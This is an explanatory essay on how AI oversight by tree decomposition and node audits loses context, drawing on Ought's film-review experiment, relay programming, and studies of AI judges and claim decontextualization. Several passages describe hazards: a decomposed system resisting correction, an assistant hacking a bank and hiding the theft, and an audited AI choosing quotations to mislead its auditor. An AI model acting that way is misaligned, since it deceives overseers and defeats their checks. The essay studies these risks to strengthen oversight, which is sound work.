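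A finite input set allows a different kind of audit, in which someone checks the overseer's response to every possible input before the tree runs. This check would not be enough, because responses that are reasonable individually can combine badly. In Christiano's example, a worker deciding how to act asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Neither question looks dangerous, but together they can produce a system that pursues a rough guess about the user's values and has a reason to resist correction.

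Wei Dai and Christiano attached different meanings to a one-line subanswer in this example, although both knew the scheme well and had time to think. In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai, who wrote the post, explains that he took a "representation of their values" to include uncertainty about what those values were. Christiano had been warning about a second question that ignored that uncertainty.

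Ought suggests giving workers a "reflect" command that turns the tree into data they can inspect. That data could include the nodes above their own, so a worker unsure which unit the parent wanted could look it up. An auditor could use the same command, though this would reduce the auditor's isolation. Ought worries that a group unable to solve a complex problem in small pieces may also be unable to understand a complex tree in small pieces.

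### The cost of reading in

Before working on a question, a person has to understand it. If a node has *T* minutes and understanding the question and its setting takes *r* of them, only *T* − *r* remain for the work. The next node pays *r* again. A task that needs *W* minutes of actual work therefore takes *W*/(*T* − *r*) workers, and the total time is

*W* × *T* / (*T* − *r*) minutes.

For an hour of actual work, rounding up to whole workers gives:

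| Minutes per worker (*T*) | Minutes to read in (*r*) | Workers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 80 |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 120 |
| 10 | 8 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 | 10 | No number is enough | – |
| 30 | 8 | 3 | 90 |

The overhead rises steeply as *r* approaches *T*, so a slightly longer turn can reduce it considerably. An auditor also has to read in, and one who uses all the allotted time to understand the question has none left to judge the answer.

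Relay programming, an experiment based on an idea of Buck Shlegeris's, shows what this is like in practice. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, reports that 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles in late 2018, each inheriting the notes and code of earlier players. Each puzzle would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. The volunteers started 40 and solved four, after 48 hours of work in total. That averages 72 minutes per puzzle started, roughly what one person might need, although the turns were unevenly spread and only 25 puzzles had more than five players.

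One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and, in a few cases, spending the entire ten minutes reading (*r* = *T* in the formula). The same player made the most progress when the notes described a task that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total without finding a mistake that was in a single line of code.

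Goldhaber and Evans note that the players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies with practice, and that nobody rigorously compared them with people working alone. Relay also differs from a tree because players inherited a shared, growing document, whereas a tree's child nodes receive separate questions. The results provide little evidence about well-written subquestions, but they show how quickly reading can use up a short turn when nobody has prepared the material for the next person.

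Anyone setting a budget should therefore estimate *r* first, perhaps by asking a few people to read a sample node and explain its question, and then make *T* several times as large. A fact that matters throughout the tree, such as the patients' age, should be included in every question it could affect. AI models can easily handle the extra text. Adding a 2,000-token briefing to 200 nodes takes 400,000 tokens in total, less than half the context window of the largest current models.

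### Can enough small pieces do the work of a large one?

A longer turn gives a person more time to read the context, but some skills may be impossible to split into smaller tasks. Christiano gives the example of a translator who has learned French from experience and cannot state the rules. If nobody sees a whole sentence, nobody can use that skill, and the translation gets worse. He accepts this loss, which results in what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries and might have to recommend a dictionary.

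Wei Dai argues that understanding a request depends on the same kind of unstated knowledge. Noticing that a sentence is ambiguous often takes a good command of the language. An overseer who works only on small pieces would take requests too literally and misread them "without realizing it". If Dai is right, a tight budget weakens the ability an auditor most needs to detect an underspecified interface.

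Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities, but he hoped that a large enough tree built from such a core would learn to, just as it might learn French from outside sources. He also distinguished mistakes from attempts to avoid correction. An assistant told to make money might hack a bank because it misunderstood what its user would accept, which is a mistake. He most wanted to rule out the assistant hiding the theft so that the user can't object. Dai replied that learning from outside experts brings back the original choice between large pieces, which could corrupt the expert or the system, and small ones, which leave out too much. Dai's objection is more serious for node audits, because context loss and drift in meaning are usually honest mistakes.

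A similar disagreement appears in the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). cousin_it asked what a tree could achieve if it had ten levels and each person had one day and ten queries. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion people, who together would do 3 million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least with pointers, but added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical person in the tree would do all day. Christiano did not answer in that thread.

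In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a partial answer from an earlier conversation, in which Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, none of them knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which people follow written rules for handling Chinese text without understanding it. If the whole system can have a property that its parts lack, it may also lack a property that every part has, such as good intentions.

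Much of the evidence from companies is discouraging. Ten engineers designing a complicated product usually spend a lot of time explaining their work to each other, because a problem with one component may be easiest to solve by changing another. Replacing them with 100 engineers who each had a tenth of the time would probably ruin the project. A tree of AI models has some advantages over a company, since copies of one model may have fewer conflicting interests, and the designers can develop a good procedure once and use it at every node. Such a procedure could greatly reduce the work of getting each node up to speed. It would help less when, as with the engineers, nobody knows in advance which facts another part of the project will need.

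The recursive language models of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab open excerpts of a long text as they need them, which is close to a working version of pointers and subcalls. They are not evidence for low-bandwidth oversight, because each call can read far more than 38 words and the method doesn't screen excerpts for attacks before the model reads them. But the model selects excerpts with code, so if the system keeps that code, an auditor can see which parts of the source the model opened before it answered, and whether it opened the methods section.

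## Choosing what to show the auditor: evidence on too little and too much context

Whatever the budget, someone has to choose which text the auditor reads. Too little text may omit a sentence that would change the verdict, and too much may cause the auditor to overlook it. Experiments have found both problems. The closest to a direct test of node audits is Ought's film-review experiment, published in January 2020, in which the judges saw very little text.

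### Ought's film-review experiment

The reviews were by the film critic Roger Ebert. The expert who wrote the root claim, at the top of each tree, had to be at least 90% confident that it was true or equally confident that it was false, and built the best case for it either way. A second expert then chose quotations against it. Each claim came in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw the claim alone.
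- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, some judges saw the claim with its subclaims and the rebuttals, while others saw one subclaim with its quotations and the rebuttals.

No judge saw the review. Each gave a probability from 0% to 100% that the claim or subclaim in front of them was true.

The experts built 51 trees, and Ought analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The researchers collected 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them at depth 2. At that depth, trees averaged 4.2 steps and each step averaged 7.5 judgments.

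Two settings, a percentile and a threshold, turn these judgments into a verdict. The percentile reduces each step's judgments to a single value. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. The step passes if this value exceeds the threshold. Under a weakest-link rule, the claim counts as false if any step in the tree fails.

The rule is strict. If a true claim's tree has four steps and each independently passes 80% of the time, the whole tree passes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). This strictness suited Ought, which put precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) first and recall (the share of true claims that are accepted) second.

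| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The first three rows overstate the method's performance because the researchers chose those settings after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall with precision above 80%. With the best setting at depth 2, one very low probability among a tree's roughly 32 judgments was usually enough to reject the claim, so every judge nearly had a veto. With the more natural choice of the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell to 0.59, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim. The results depended this much on the settings because different people gave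 very different probabilities for the same step.

The experiment also could not show that splitting the argument further helped. With the best settings for each depth, judges accepted nine true claims and two false ones at depth 1, and ten true claims and one false one at depth 2. This small difference may have come from the extra text available at depth 2, where judges of a root claim could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals. Judges at depth 1 read 200 characters of each kind of quotation. The claims were also a narrow sample, since Ought's staff wrote them and chose ones that suited a small tree.

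### A quotation that misleads without the rest of the review

The clearest finding about context concerns true quotations that support false claims. Write *S* for the claim, *q* for a short quotation and *t* for the whole review. In several trees,

*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

One false claim was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". Its author supported it with two quotations from Ebert's review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Ebert was using "kids" and "brats" as insults for immature people in their twenties, and he mentions elsewhere in the review that one of them has graduated from college. A judge who saw only these quotations could reasonably think the activists were teenagers.

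The second expert had to correct this impression in 200 characters, using only Ebert's words. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant remarks were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the claim, and 0.1 means odds of 9 to 1 against it, so a rebuttal that conveyed the whole difference would have to shift the odds by a factor of at least 13.5.

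Better judges would not solve this problem, because someone who believes the claim based on those quotations has reasoned correctly. The step is not self-contained, and the correct verdict reverses when the rest of the review is added.

However, most of the false passes had another cause. Ought examined the errors made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and counted nine false claims that passed (the precision reported for that setting implies eight). Each error could have more than one cause. Ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed to three. In eight, the judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no support in what they were shown, and in eight the step was too complex.

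One of these claims said a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer discussed the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism and its reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them said that the reviewer wanted people to see the political statement, and in fact the reviewer wanted them to see the film's artistic treatment of history. A judge could have spotted this gap from the claim and subclaims alone. The opposing expert could only quote the review, and so had no way to point out that the argument about it lacked a premise.

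Twelve true claims failed. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of these failures, and in five it was unclear whether the root claim was true. One review spends a paragraph on the small humiliations a decent woman endures before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence in it does, so an honest author limited to short quotations has little evidence to present. A tight limit on context therefore makes true claims harder to defend, as well as helping false ones.

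### Showing only a step's premises

Work on mathematical reasoning suggests that a judge does not always do better with more text, so raising the limit may not help. The premises-only method of Mukherjee and colleagues, which checks each step of a solution against only the earlier steps it depends on, found more errors than giving the same model everything that came before. The figures below show the percentage of steps of each type that the model classified correctly, for grade-school problems that the solver got wrong.

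| Model and context | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The gains in the last column are the largest, but they are weak evidence about the effect of context, because the premises-only method uses a program to identify accumulation errors, while the other method asks the model to recognise them. Native errors allow a fairer comparison. The gains there were 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, although the prompts also differed.

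To choose the premises, the model read the problem and every earlier step, then listed the ones the next step relied on. Asking about each earlier step separately took more work and gave worse results, because the models tended to include steps that mattered only indirectly. The researchers compared these lists with reference lists made by OpenAI's o1-preview. When they checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with o1-preview on 4. The larger models found about 90% or more of the reference premises but also listed quite a few unnecessary steps. This is the safer mistake, because a checker can ignore an extra premise but can't supply a missing one.

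Somebody still read everything, then. The method spares the checker, but the selector has to know the whole solution so far.

It is also not obvious why the shorter context helped. The solutions averaged only 7.3 steps, so the amount of text is very unlikely to have overwhelmed the models. When they saw all the earlier steps, they tended to call everything correct. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, classified every step correctly when the whole solution was right, but only 41% of steps when the final answer was wrong. With less context, models were more likely to report an error, even where there was none. On correct solutions to harder competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78%. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 91% to 51%, and it did worse overall on those problems. Part of the benefit therefore came from greater strictness, which a supervisor might have obtained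 more easily by changing the instructions.

### Selected context for AI agents

A similar comparison exists for AI agents that hand out work. In the system that Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AORCHESTRA*, a main agent never acts directly. It creates a sub-agent for each subtask and gives it an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model. To isolate the effect of context, the researchers changed only that item, on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require web searches and work with files. The percentages they report for each level of difficulty correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

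| Context given to sub-agents | Level 1 (19 tasks) | Level 2 (27 tasks) | Level 3 (4 tasks) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the instruction | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 |
| Everything the main agent had | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 |
| What the main agent selected | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 |

The averages printed in the paper are 86%, 84% and 96%, but the level scores imply 84%, 84% and 92%. Selected context scored highest in both sets, though by the level scores its lead is four tasks out of 50, which could easily be luck. Ruan and colleagues explain that sub-agents without context lacked important details from earlier steps, and that those given the full context also received irrelevant material.

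These agents were doing tasks rather than auditing them. An agent that lacks a file name will usually find out when a command fails, but an auditor gets no error message when the patients' age is missing.

### Newer tests with human judges

People who judge with too little context seem to be generous. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate replies from 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Each worker saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation. Those who saw none rated more replies as relevant, apparently because they had no grounds for objecting. Ought's judges had the same tendency, and gave most claims, including false ones, an average probability above 50%.

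The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the workers agreed. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

| What the workers saw before the reply | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| The whole conversation | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request for a film | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
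| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Showing workers the whole conversation helped with rating relevance but not usefulness, partly because it could reveal conflicting evidence. For example, a user might be offered a film they had already mentioned seeing and then say they planned to watch it. Workers who knew both facts disagreed about whether the suggestion was useful, but they wouldn't necessarily have judged better without knowing them. The study had no ratings from the users themselves to check whether workers who agreed more were also more accurate.

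The simplest selection method worked best. A program searched for phrases such as "looking for" and copied the user's first request. This worked well because users in these conversations rarely changed their minds about what they wanted. GPT-4's paraphrases did worse, and some workers complained that its summaries didn't convey the user's feelings. This is a reason for an auditor to prefer the original words to a paraphrase or summary.

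### Newer tests with model judges

An AI judge sometimes cannot do its task without the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When shown the passages, the same judge pointed out that the first gave a price per square foot.

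The researchers, who work at a startup called Hosho, ran a long series of tests in which they changed only what the judge saw. In one test, three models judged 1,100 claims, and guessing would have scored 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the best score without the document was still far below the worst score with it.

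Unlike the crowdworkers, these judges were harsh when they had too little context. One judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences in a set of news summaries when it didn't have the article, compared with 31% when it did. The models had been told to look for defects, which may explain why they differed from the crowdworkers. Missing context can therefore bias verdicts in either direction, and a correction for an auditor's bias shouldn't assume that the direction is always the same.

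Kumar and colleagues found that a judge needed only a small part of the source to catch most errors. For 166 answers, they gave it just the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. The judge found 91% of the errors that human annotators had marked, compared with 93% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge received everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. Another model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error, so the exact percentages depend partly on that model.

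Irrelevant text did little damage so long as the right passage was there. Burying the source among as many as ten unrelated documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 points. Three other kinds of context caused more trouble:

- *The wrong source.* A document of the same kind and length, taken from another item, raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The right document lowered them to 7.5.
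- *A model answer.* When the judge had a news article and also a good summary written by a person, it flagged 70% of correct sentences instead of 31%. It seems to have treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported, although two good summaries can mention different facts. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped.
- *The question without the source.* In one test, the judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. The researchers suspect that the question prompted the judge to rely on its own beliefs, though the wording of the two prompts also differed.

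The third result is a problem for node audits because the auditor always sees the question. It is a reason to give the auditor evidence as well, and to ask whether that evidence supports the answer.

A judge's earlier work can also affect its later verdicts. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that models check a piece of work more leniently after seeing a completed audit and repair of a different one. An AI auditor should therefore start each node with an empty context, even though reusing a long session would be convenient.

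Code review provides the strongest evidence that relevant-looking material can hurt performance. Deepak Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, had eight models review 100 proposed software changes and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. All eight did worse with the fullest context than with a version containing little more than the changed lines and a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a scale that rewards finding real problems and penalises invented ones. The fullest version was only about 500 tokens longer, and a program had selected the extra material because it was connected to the change. Scores fell most on problems that required understanding the surrounding code, where the extra context should have helped.

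Two other studies had similar results. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT's comments matched human reviewers' comments less often when the prompt included more of the code. But human reviewers don't mention every fault, so a comment that doesn't match theirs isn't always wrong. *AACR-Bench* (2026) traces some incorrect comments to irrelevant code that a search had retrieved. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether requests are safe. Irrelevant context barely changed most judges' scores, and an explanation of the request consistently helped on one of the two prompt sets, the one with novel requests.

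All the judges in these studies are weaker than the best current models, which may handle surplus text better. But even a better model can't read a passage it wasn't given, so including a few unnecessary paragraphs is usually less risky than omitting something the auditor needs.

Acting on an ill-informed verdict can also be worse than acting without one. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, models revised their answers after criticism from a judge who had not seen the instructions, and the share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers gave no criticism and only told the models to revise, the share rose to 87%.

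### When the selector hides what matters

In these comparisons, the context was selected by a program that picked the nearest sentences or by an agent that wanted its sub-agent to succeed. Neither had a reason to mislead the judge. In AI oversight, the answer's author may be the system being audited. An author who wants the high-school claim to pass can quote only "rich kids angry at their parents". The quotation is genuine, so checking its accuracy against the review would find no error.

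A condition that Kumar and colleagues adapt from control theory states what a selection has to achieve. Let *w* be the whole source, *h*(*w*) the selection from it, and *a*(*y*, *w*) the correct verdict on an answer *y* given that source. The selection is adequate if

*h*(*w*) = *h*(*w*′) implies *a*(*y*, *w*) = *a*(*y*, *w*′).

In other words, if two possible sources would lead to the same selection, they must deserve the same verdict. They require this for every answer, but an audit of one node needs it only for the answer under review. The high-school claim fails this test because two reviews could both contain the quotations about kids and brats, one of a film about teenagers and one of a film about graduates. An auditor who sees only the quotations must give both the same verdict, and will be wrong about one of them. Adding one sentence about the characters' ages would distinguish the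 two.

Auditors are also bad at noticing omissions unless told to look for them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested model judges on reasoning with planted errors, using three prompts. The judges caught more than 75% of contradictions and invented facts with every prompt. They caught 31% of omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, 79% when given a list of error types, and 90% when asked specifically about omissions. But with the last prompt, they also wrongly rejected 50% of sound reasoning, up from 20%. Listing the error types caused no such increase, so it is the better default for an auditor's instructions.

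How the selected evidence is presented also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated sentences with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. They relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence. They did not rely on it too much when they saw only its evidence, only search results, or a debate with opposing verdicts. An auditor should therefore read the selected passages before learning what the selector concluded from them. The auditor has to see the node's own answer at some point, but does not need to see how confident its author was.

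### Author selects, opponent adds, auditor opens more

The simplest rule is to let the author choose the passages. The author knows the source and can find the relevant parts quickly, and this is often good enough when nobody has a motive to deceive. An auditor can also learn from a motivated author's choice. If the film were about high-school students, a 5,000-character review would probably contain a sentence stating it, and an author trying to persuade would have quoted that sentence. Relying on a vague word like "kids" suggests that the author had nothing better to quote. But this inference is only as reliable as the auditor's idea of what the source should contain, and it wrongly counts against true claims whose evidence is spread over a paragraph.

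A second rule lets an opponent who has read the whole source add to the selection. Ought's experiment combined this rule with the first, but the opponent could add only quotations, which could not expose a missing premise or sum up remarks from all over a review. Ought proposed letting opponents also make their own claims, such as "One activist has finished college, so 'kids' is an insult, not an age." This claim is under 100 characters and makes a point that no quotation did. Such claims also need checking, so Ought suggested giving each rebuttal its own supporting quotations and a rebuttal in turn.

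Opponents also have limits. Two of the false claims that passed had badly chosen rebuttals. An opponent can mislead by omission, just as an author can, or overwhelm the auditor with objections unless the rules limit their length. An opponent must also know why a fact matters before bringing it up. In the scanner tree, an opponent who had read the entire trial would see that it enrolled adults, but would have no reason to say so unless it knew that the hospital treats only children.

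The third rule lets the auditor open more of the source. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a tool like this for people who check an AI model's reasoning. It identifies each step's premises using Mukherjee and colleagues' method, marks steps that may be wrong, and shows the original text on request. In interviews, 16 participants found this helpful, but the researchers did not measure how many errors people missed because they never opened the right passage.

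The main danger of the third rule is that a judge can misread the text without feeling any doubt. A judge who reads "rich kids" and pictures teenagers, for example, has no reason to look further. Opening more text also takes time and undoes some of the protection that low-bandwidth schemes offer.

| Rule | Most useful against | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Author selects | Honest clutter | Anything the author prefers to leave out |
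| Opponent adds | Quotations taken out of context | Facts whose importance the opponent doesn't know |
| Auditor opens more | Doubts that the visible text raises | Omissions that raise no doubt |

The second and third rules work well together, because the opponent can raise the doubt that leads the auditor to the right page. In practice, the author could submit numbered passages, each with the sentences around it, and the opponent could add passages of the same total length, with one line on why each matters. The auditor could open the source around any of them and would have to cite a passage for every objection. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, numbering the sentences and requiring citations cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered the share of errors found by only half a percentage point. The opponent also needs any briefing that goes out with the questions,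 because otherwise the one person looking for objections won't know why the patients' age matters.

To check whether the selections are good enough, the supervisor can give a random sample of nodes to a second auditor who reads the whole source. Each changed verdict is a possible case of context loss. Some verdicts will change only because auditors disagree, so a third auditor should judge the same nodes from the original selection to measure how often that happens. The sample also has to be reasonably large. If none of 50 verdicts changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, or a dozen wrong or doubtful verdicts in a tree of 200 nodes.

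## Checking that the question can be understood on its own

Well-chosen passages from the trial are of little use if the question doesn't mention that the patients are children. The auditor therefore has to judge whether a stranger would reach the right answer from the question's wording alone.

It helps to read the question first, before the answer or any supporting text, and write down what it leaves open. Someone who reads the other material first may fill the gaps without noticing. These are the usual gaps, with invented examples:

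| What may be missing | Incomplete wording | Complete wording |
|---|---|---|
| A name | How accurate is it? | How accurate is scanner A? |
| Time or place | Is scanner A approved? | Was scanner A approved for sale in France in June 2026? |
| A comparison | Is scanner A more accurate? | Is scanner A more accurate than scanner B? |
| A unit | How much does scanner A cost? | What is the purchase price of scanner A in euros? |
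| A condition | How accurate is scanner A? | How accurate is scanner A in children? |
| Who said it | Scanner A detects 98% of cases. | The manufacturer reports that scanner A detects 98% of cases. |
| Support for an assumption | Which trial of scanner A in children was the largest? | Has anyone tested scanner A in children? |

Removing a hidden assumption from a question can make the question impossible to understand on its own. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) splits the claim that San Jose is the biggest city in Texas into the question of whether San Jose is in Texas and the follow-up "If yes, is it the biggest?" This removes the assumption that San Jose is in Texas, but nobody could answer the second question without having seen the first.

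Software can catch the most obvious faults. *SteerSearch* (2026) has a model reject subquestions that contain an unfilled placeholder or a phrase such as "that person" or "the previous result". In *DeFT-RAG*, Kang and Li (2026) describe how such a phrase misdirected a program that had planned its subquestions in advance. The program searched for the city where "the performer" had formed a band before identifying the performer. It found pages about bands from other cities and never looked for the performer. Their own system writes each subquestion only after the earlier answers have arrived, so it can ask about "the North Sea" instead of "that sea".

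They call a subquestion self-contained if it names everything it asks about and doesn't depend on the answer to another subquestion. They argue that such a question has the same answer whichever larger question it came from. On 1,000 questions, their system reused stored answers for 23.1% of its subquestions without losing accuracy. But these subquestions were factual look-ups, such as the city where a whiskey company has its headquarters. "How accurate is scanner A?" also names everything it asks about, but a children's hospital and a hospital for adults need different answers.

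An auditor can test a question without any extra information by imagining two parents who might send exactly the same words. If they would need different answers, the question is missing context.

### How fact-checkers rewrite lifted sentences

Fact-checkers have the same problem when they take a sentence out of an article to check it. They solve it by decontextualization, which means rewriting the sentence so that a reader can understand it without further context and it still means what it meant in the article. This is the usual definition, for which Metropolitansky and Larson cite 2021 work by Eunsol Choi and colleagues.

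The problem grew once researchers began to split long AI-written answers into short claims. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) gives the example "it happened on Jan 6, 2021", which nobody can check on its own. It instructs annotators to replace such pronouns with names, but to keep two sentences together if they depend strongly on each other. Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, rewrote central sentences from documents and found that this also improved the search for evidence.

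Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett's *Molecular Facts* (2024) aimed for claims with just enough context, and focused on names that several people share. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this method makes a model choose one of those people even when the text doesn't make clear which one is meant. The model may then choose from memory and introduce a mistake.

*FaithLens* (2025) uses a simple version of the procedure in its prompt. A model first decides whether the claim can stand alone and, if it can't, makes the smallest change that fixes it. For example, "In this state, people enjoyed certain rights" becomes a claim about "the state of nature". Without the change, a reader might think "state" meant a country.

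*PRISMA* (2026) has similar rules for questions. A model that repairs a subquestion must preserve its intent and answer type, and must not add entities or facts. If the only problem is missing evidence, the model leaves the wording unchanged. Auditors could adopt this last rule, because a question that is merely hard to answer can look like a badly written one.

### Too little context and too much

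A longer claim is easier to understand but gives the checker more to verify. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. Someone who checks only "France has a population of 64.5 million" may find a figure that includes the overseas departments and reject a true statement. Keeping the year and the exclusion in the claim prevents this, but then an error in the year alone makes the whole claim false.

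Their system stores the core statement and attaches each detail to it separately, so a checker can mark which part is wrong. If only the year is wrong, two of the three parts still count as correct. On 157 AI-written biographies, scoring the parts separately brought the system's scores closer to human ones. With the researchers' main model, the average difference fell from 0.092 to 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor can use the same format to locate a fault but shouldn't give partial credit, because if "in children" fails, the parent can't use the 98%.

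A rewriter may also add details that the source never contained. Liu and colleagues had two AI judges examine facts extracted by three methods. The judges rated 97 to 99% of the facts from biographies as self-contained, and 91 to 98% of those from answers on more abstract subjects. VeriScore, a method that writes the details into full sentences, had the highest share of self-contained facts. But on the abstract subjects, only 95.7 to 97.0% of its claims followed from the source, compared with 98.1 to 98.5% for TriQua. The researchers read some of VeriScore's claims and found additions that had no basis in the text.

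These rates probably make all three methods look better than they are. The judges looked mainly for unresolved references, such as pronouns and relative dates, and did not count ambiguity that was already in the source, so they would probably have passed "How accurate is scanner A?"

Sometimes it is best not to split a claim at all. Liu and colleagues found that when a checker already had the evidence for a short claim, judging the claim whole worked slightly better than TriQua. On a 100-point score that combines precision and recall, judging claims whole scored 86.2 to TriQua's 85.9 with one model, and 87.6 to 83.5 with a smaller one.

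### Testing context by its effect on the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson consider it too subjective to ask readers whether a claim has enough context. They compare the results of fact-checking the claim with and without the missing context, in three steps:

1. A model writes *C*⁺, the fullest version of the claim *C* that the surrounding text allows. *C* must follow from *C*⁺. If there is nothing to add, the test ends here.
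2. A fact-checking system searches for evidence for each version separately. Call the results *E* and *E*⁺.
3. The system checks whether *E* supports *C* and whether *E*⁺ supports *C*⁺. If *E* supports *C*, it also checks whether *E* supports *C*⁺.

In the podcast example, *C* is "John Smith supports government regulations." *C*⁺ adds that he did so in the latest episode of Jane Doe's podcast on electric vehicles. A search for *C* might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare, so the system marks *C* as unsupported. A search for *C*⁺ might find the episode, which supports *C*⁺. The verdicts differ, so *C* lacks context that matters. If Smith had supported regulation on every subject, the same omission would have been harmless. The result therefore depends on the available evidence as well as the wording.

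The test has seven possible outcomes:

| Is *C* supported? | Is *C*⁺ supported? | Does *E* support *C*⁺? | How the test counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to add | – | – | Good |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Yes | Yes | No | Bad, because the evidence may concern something else |
| Yes | No | Yes | Good, because the shorter claim found better evidence |
| Yes | No | No | Bad, because the verdict changes |
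| No | Yes | – | Bad, because the verdict changes |
| No | No | – | Good, because the verdicts agree |

The researchers used this test to compare their own extraction method, Claimify, with three others. All four worked with GPT-4o on answers that Microsoft's Copilot had written, and 49,791 claims went into the comparison. These are the results with Google as the search engine, as percentages of each method's claims:

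| Method | Good outcomes | Verdict changed | Same verdict, but *E* did not support *C*⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 80.6 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| DnD | 78.4 | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| VeriScore | 78.3 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| SAFE | 78.2 | 12.5 | 9.2 |

Claimify had the most good outcomes, but only by a small margin. With Bing, its lead over VeriScore shrank to 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. If only changed verdicts count, the two methods performed almost equally with either search engine.

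For all four methods, the verdict changed for about one claim in eight. Some of those changes may not have been caused by lost context. The checker rejected a claim if any part of it lacked support, so a *C*⁺ with many details was easier to reject than a plain *C*. The model also sometimes added details from memory. In one case it expanded a claim about African drums into a list of six kinds, though the text had mentioned only the djembe. The researchers examined 80 of these expansions and found 76 valid.

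The test could also miss lost context in other ways. If the system found no evidence for either version, it counted the outcome as good, though a failed search is little indication of whether the claim was complete. If the model failed to identify the missing context in the first step, the claim passed without any search. For example, the claim that feature writing was a "new" Pulitzer Prize category passed this way, although it left out that "new" meant any time after 1917.

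### Systems that may refuse to rewrite

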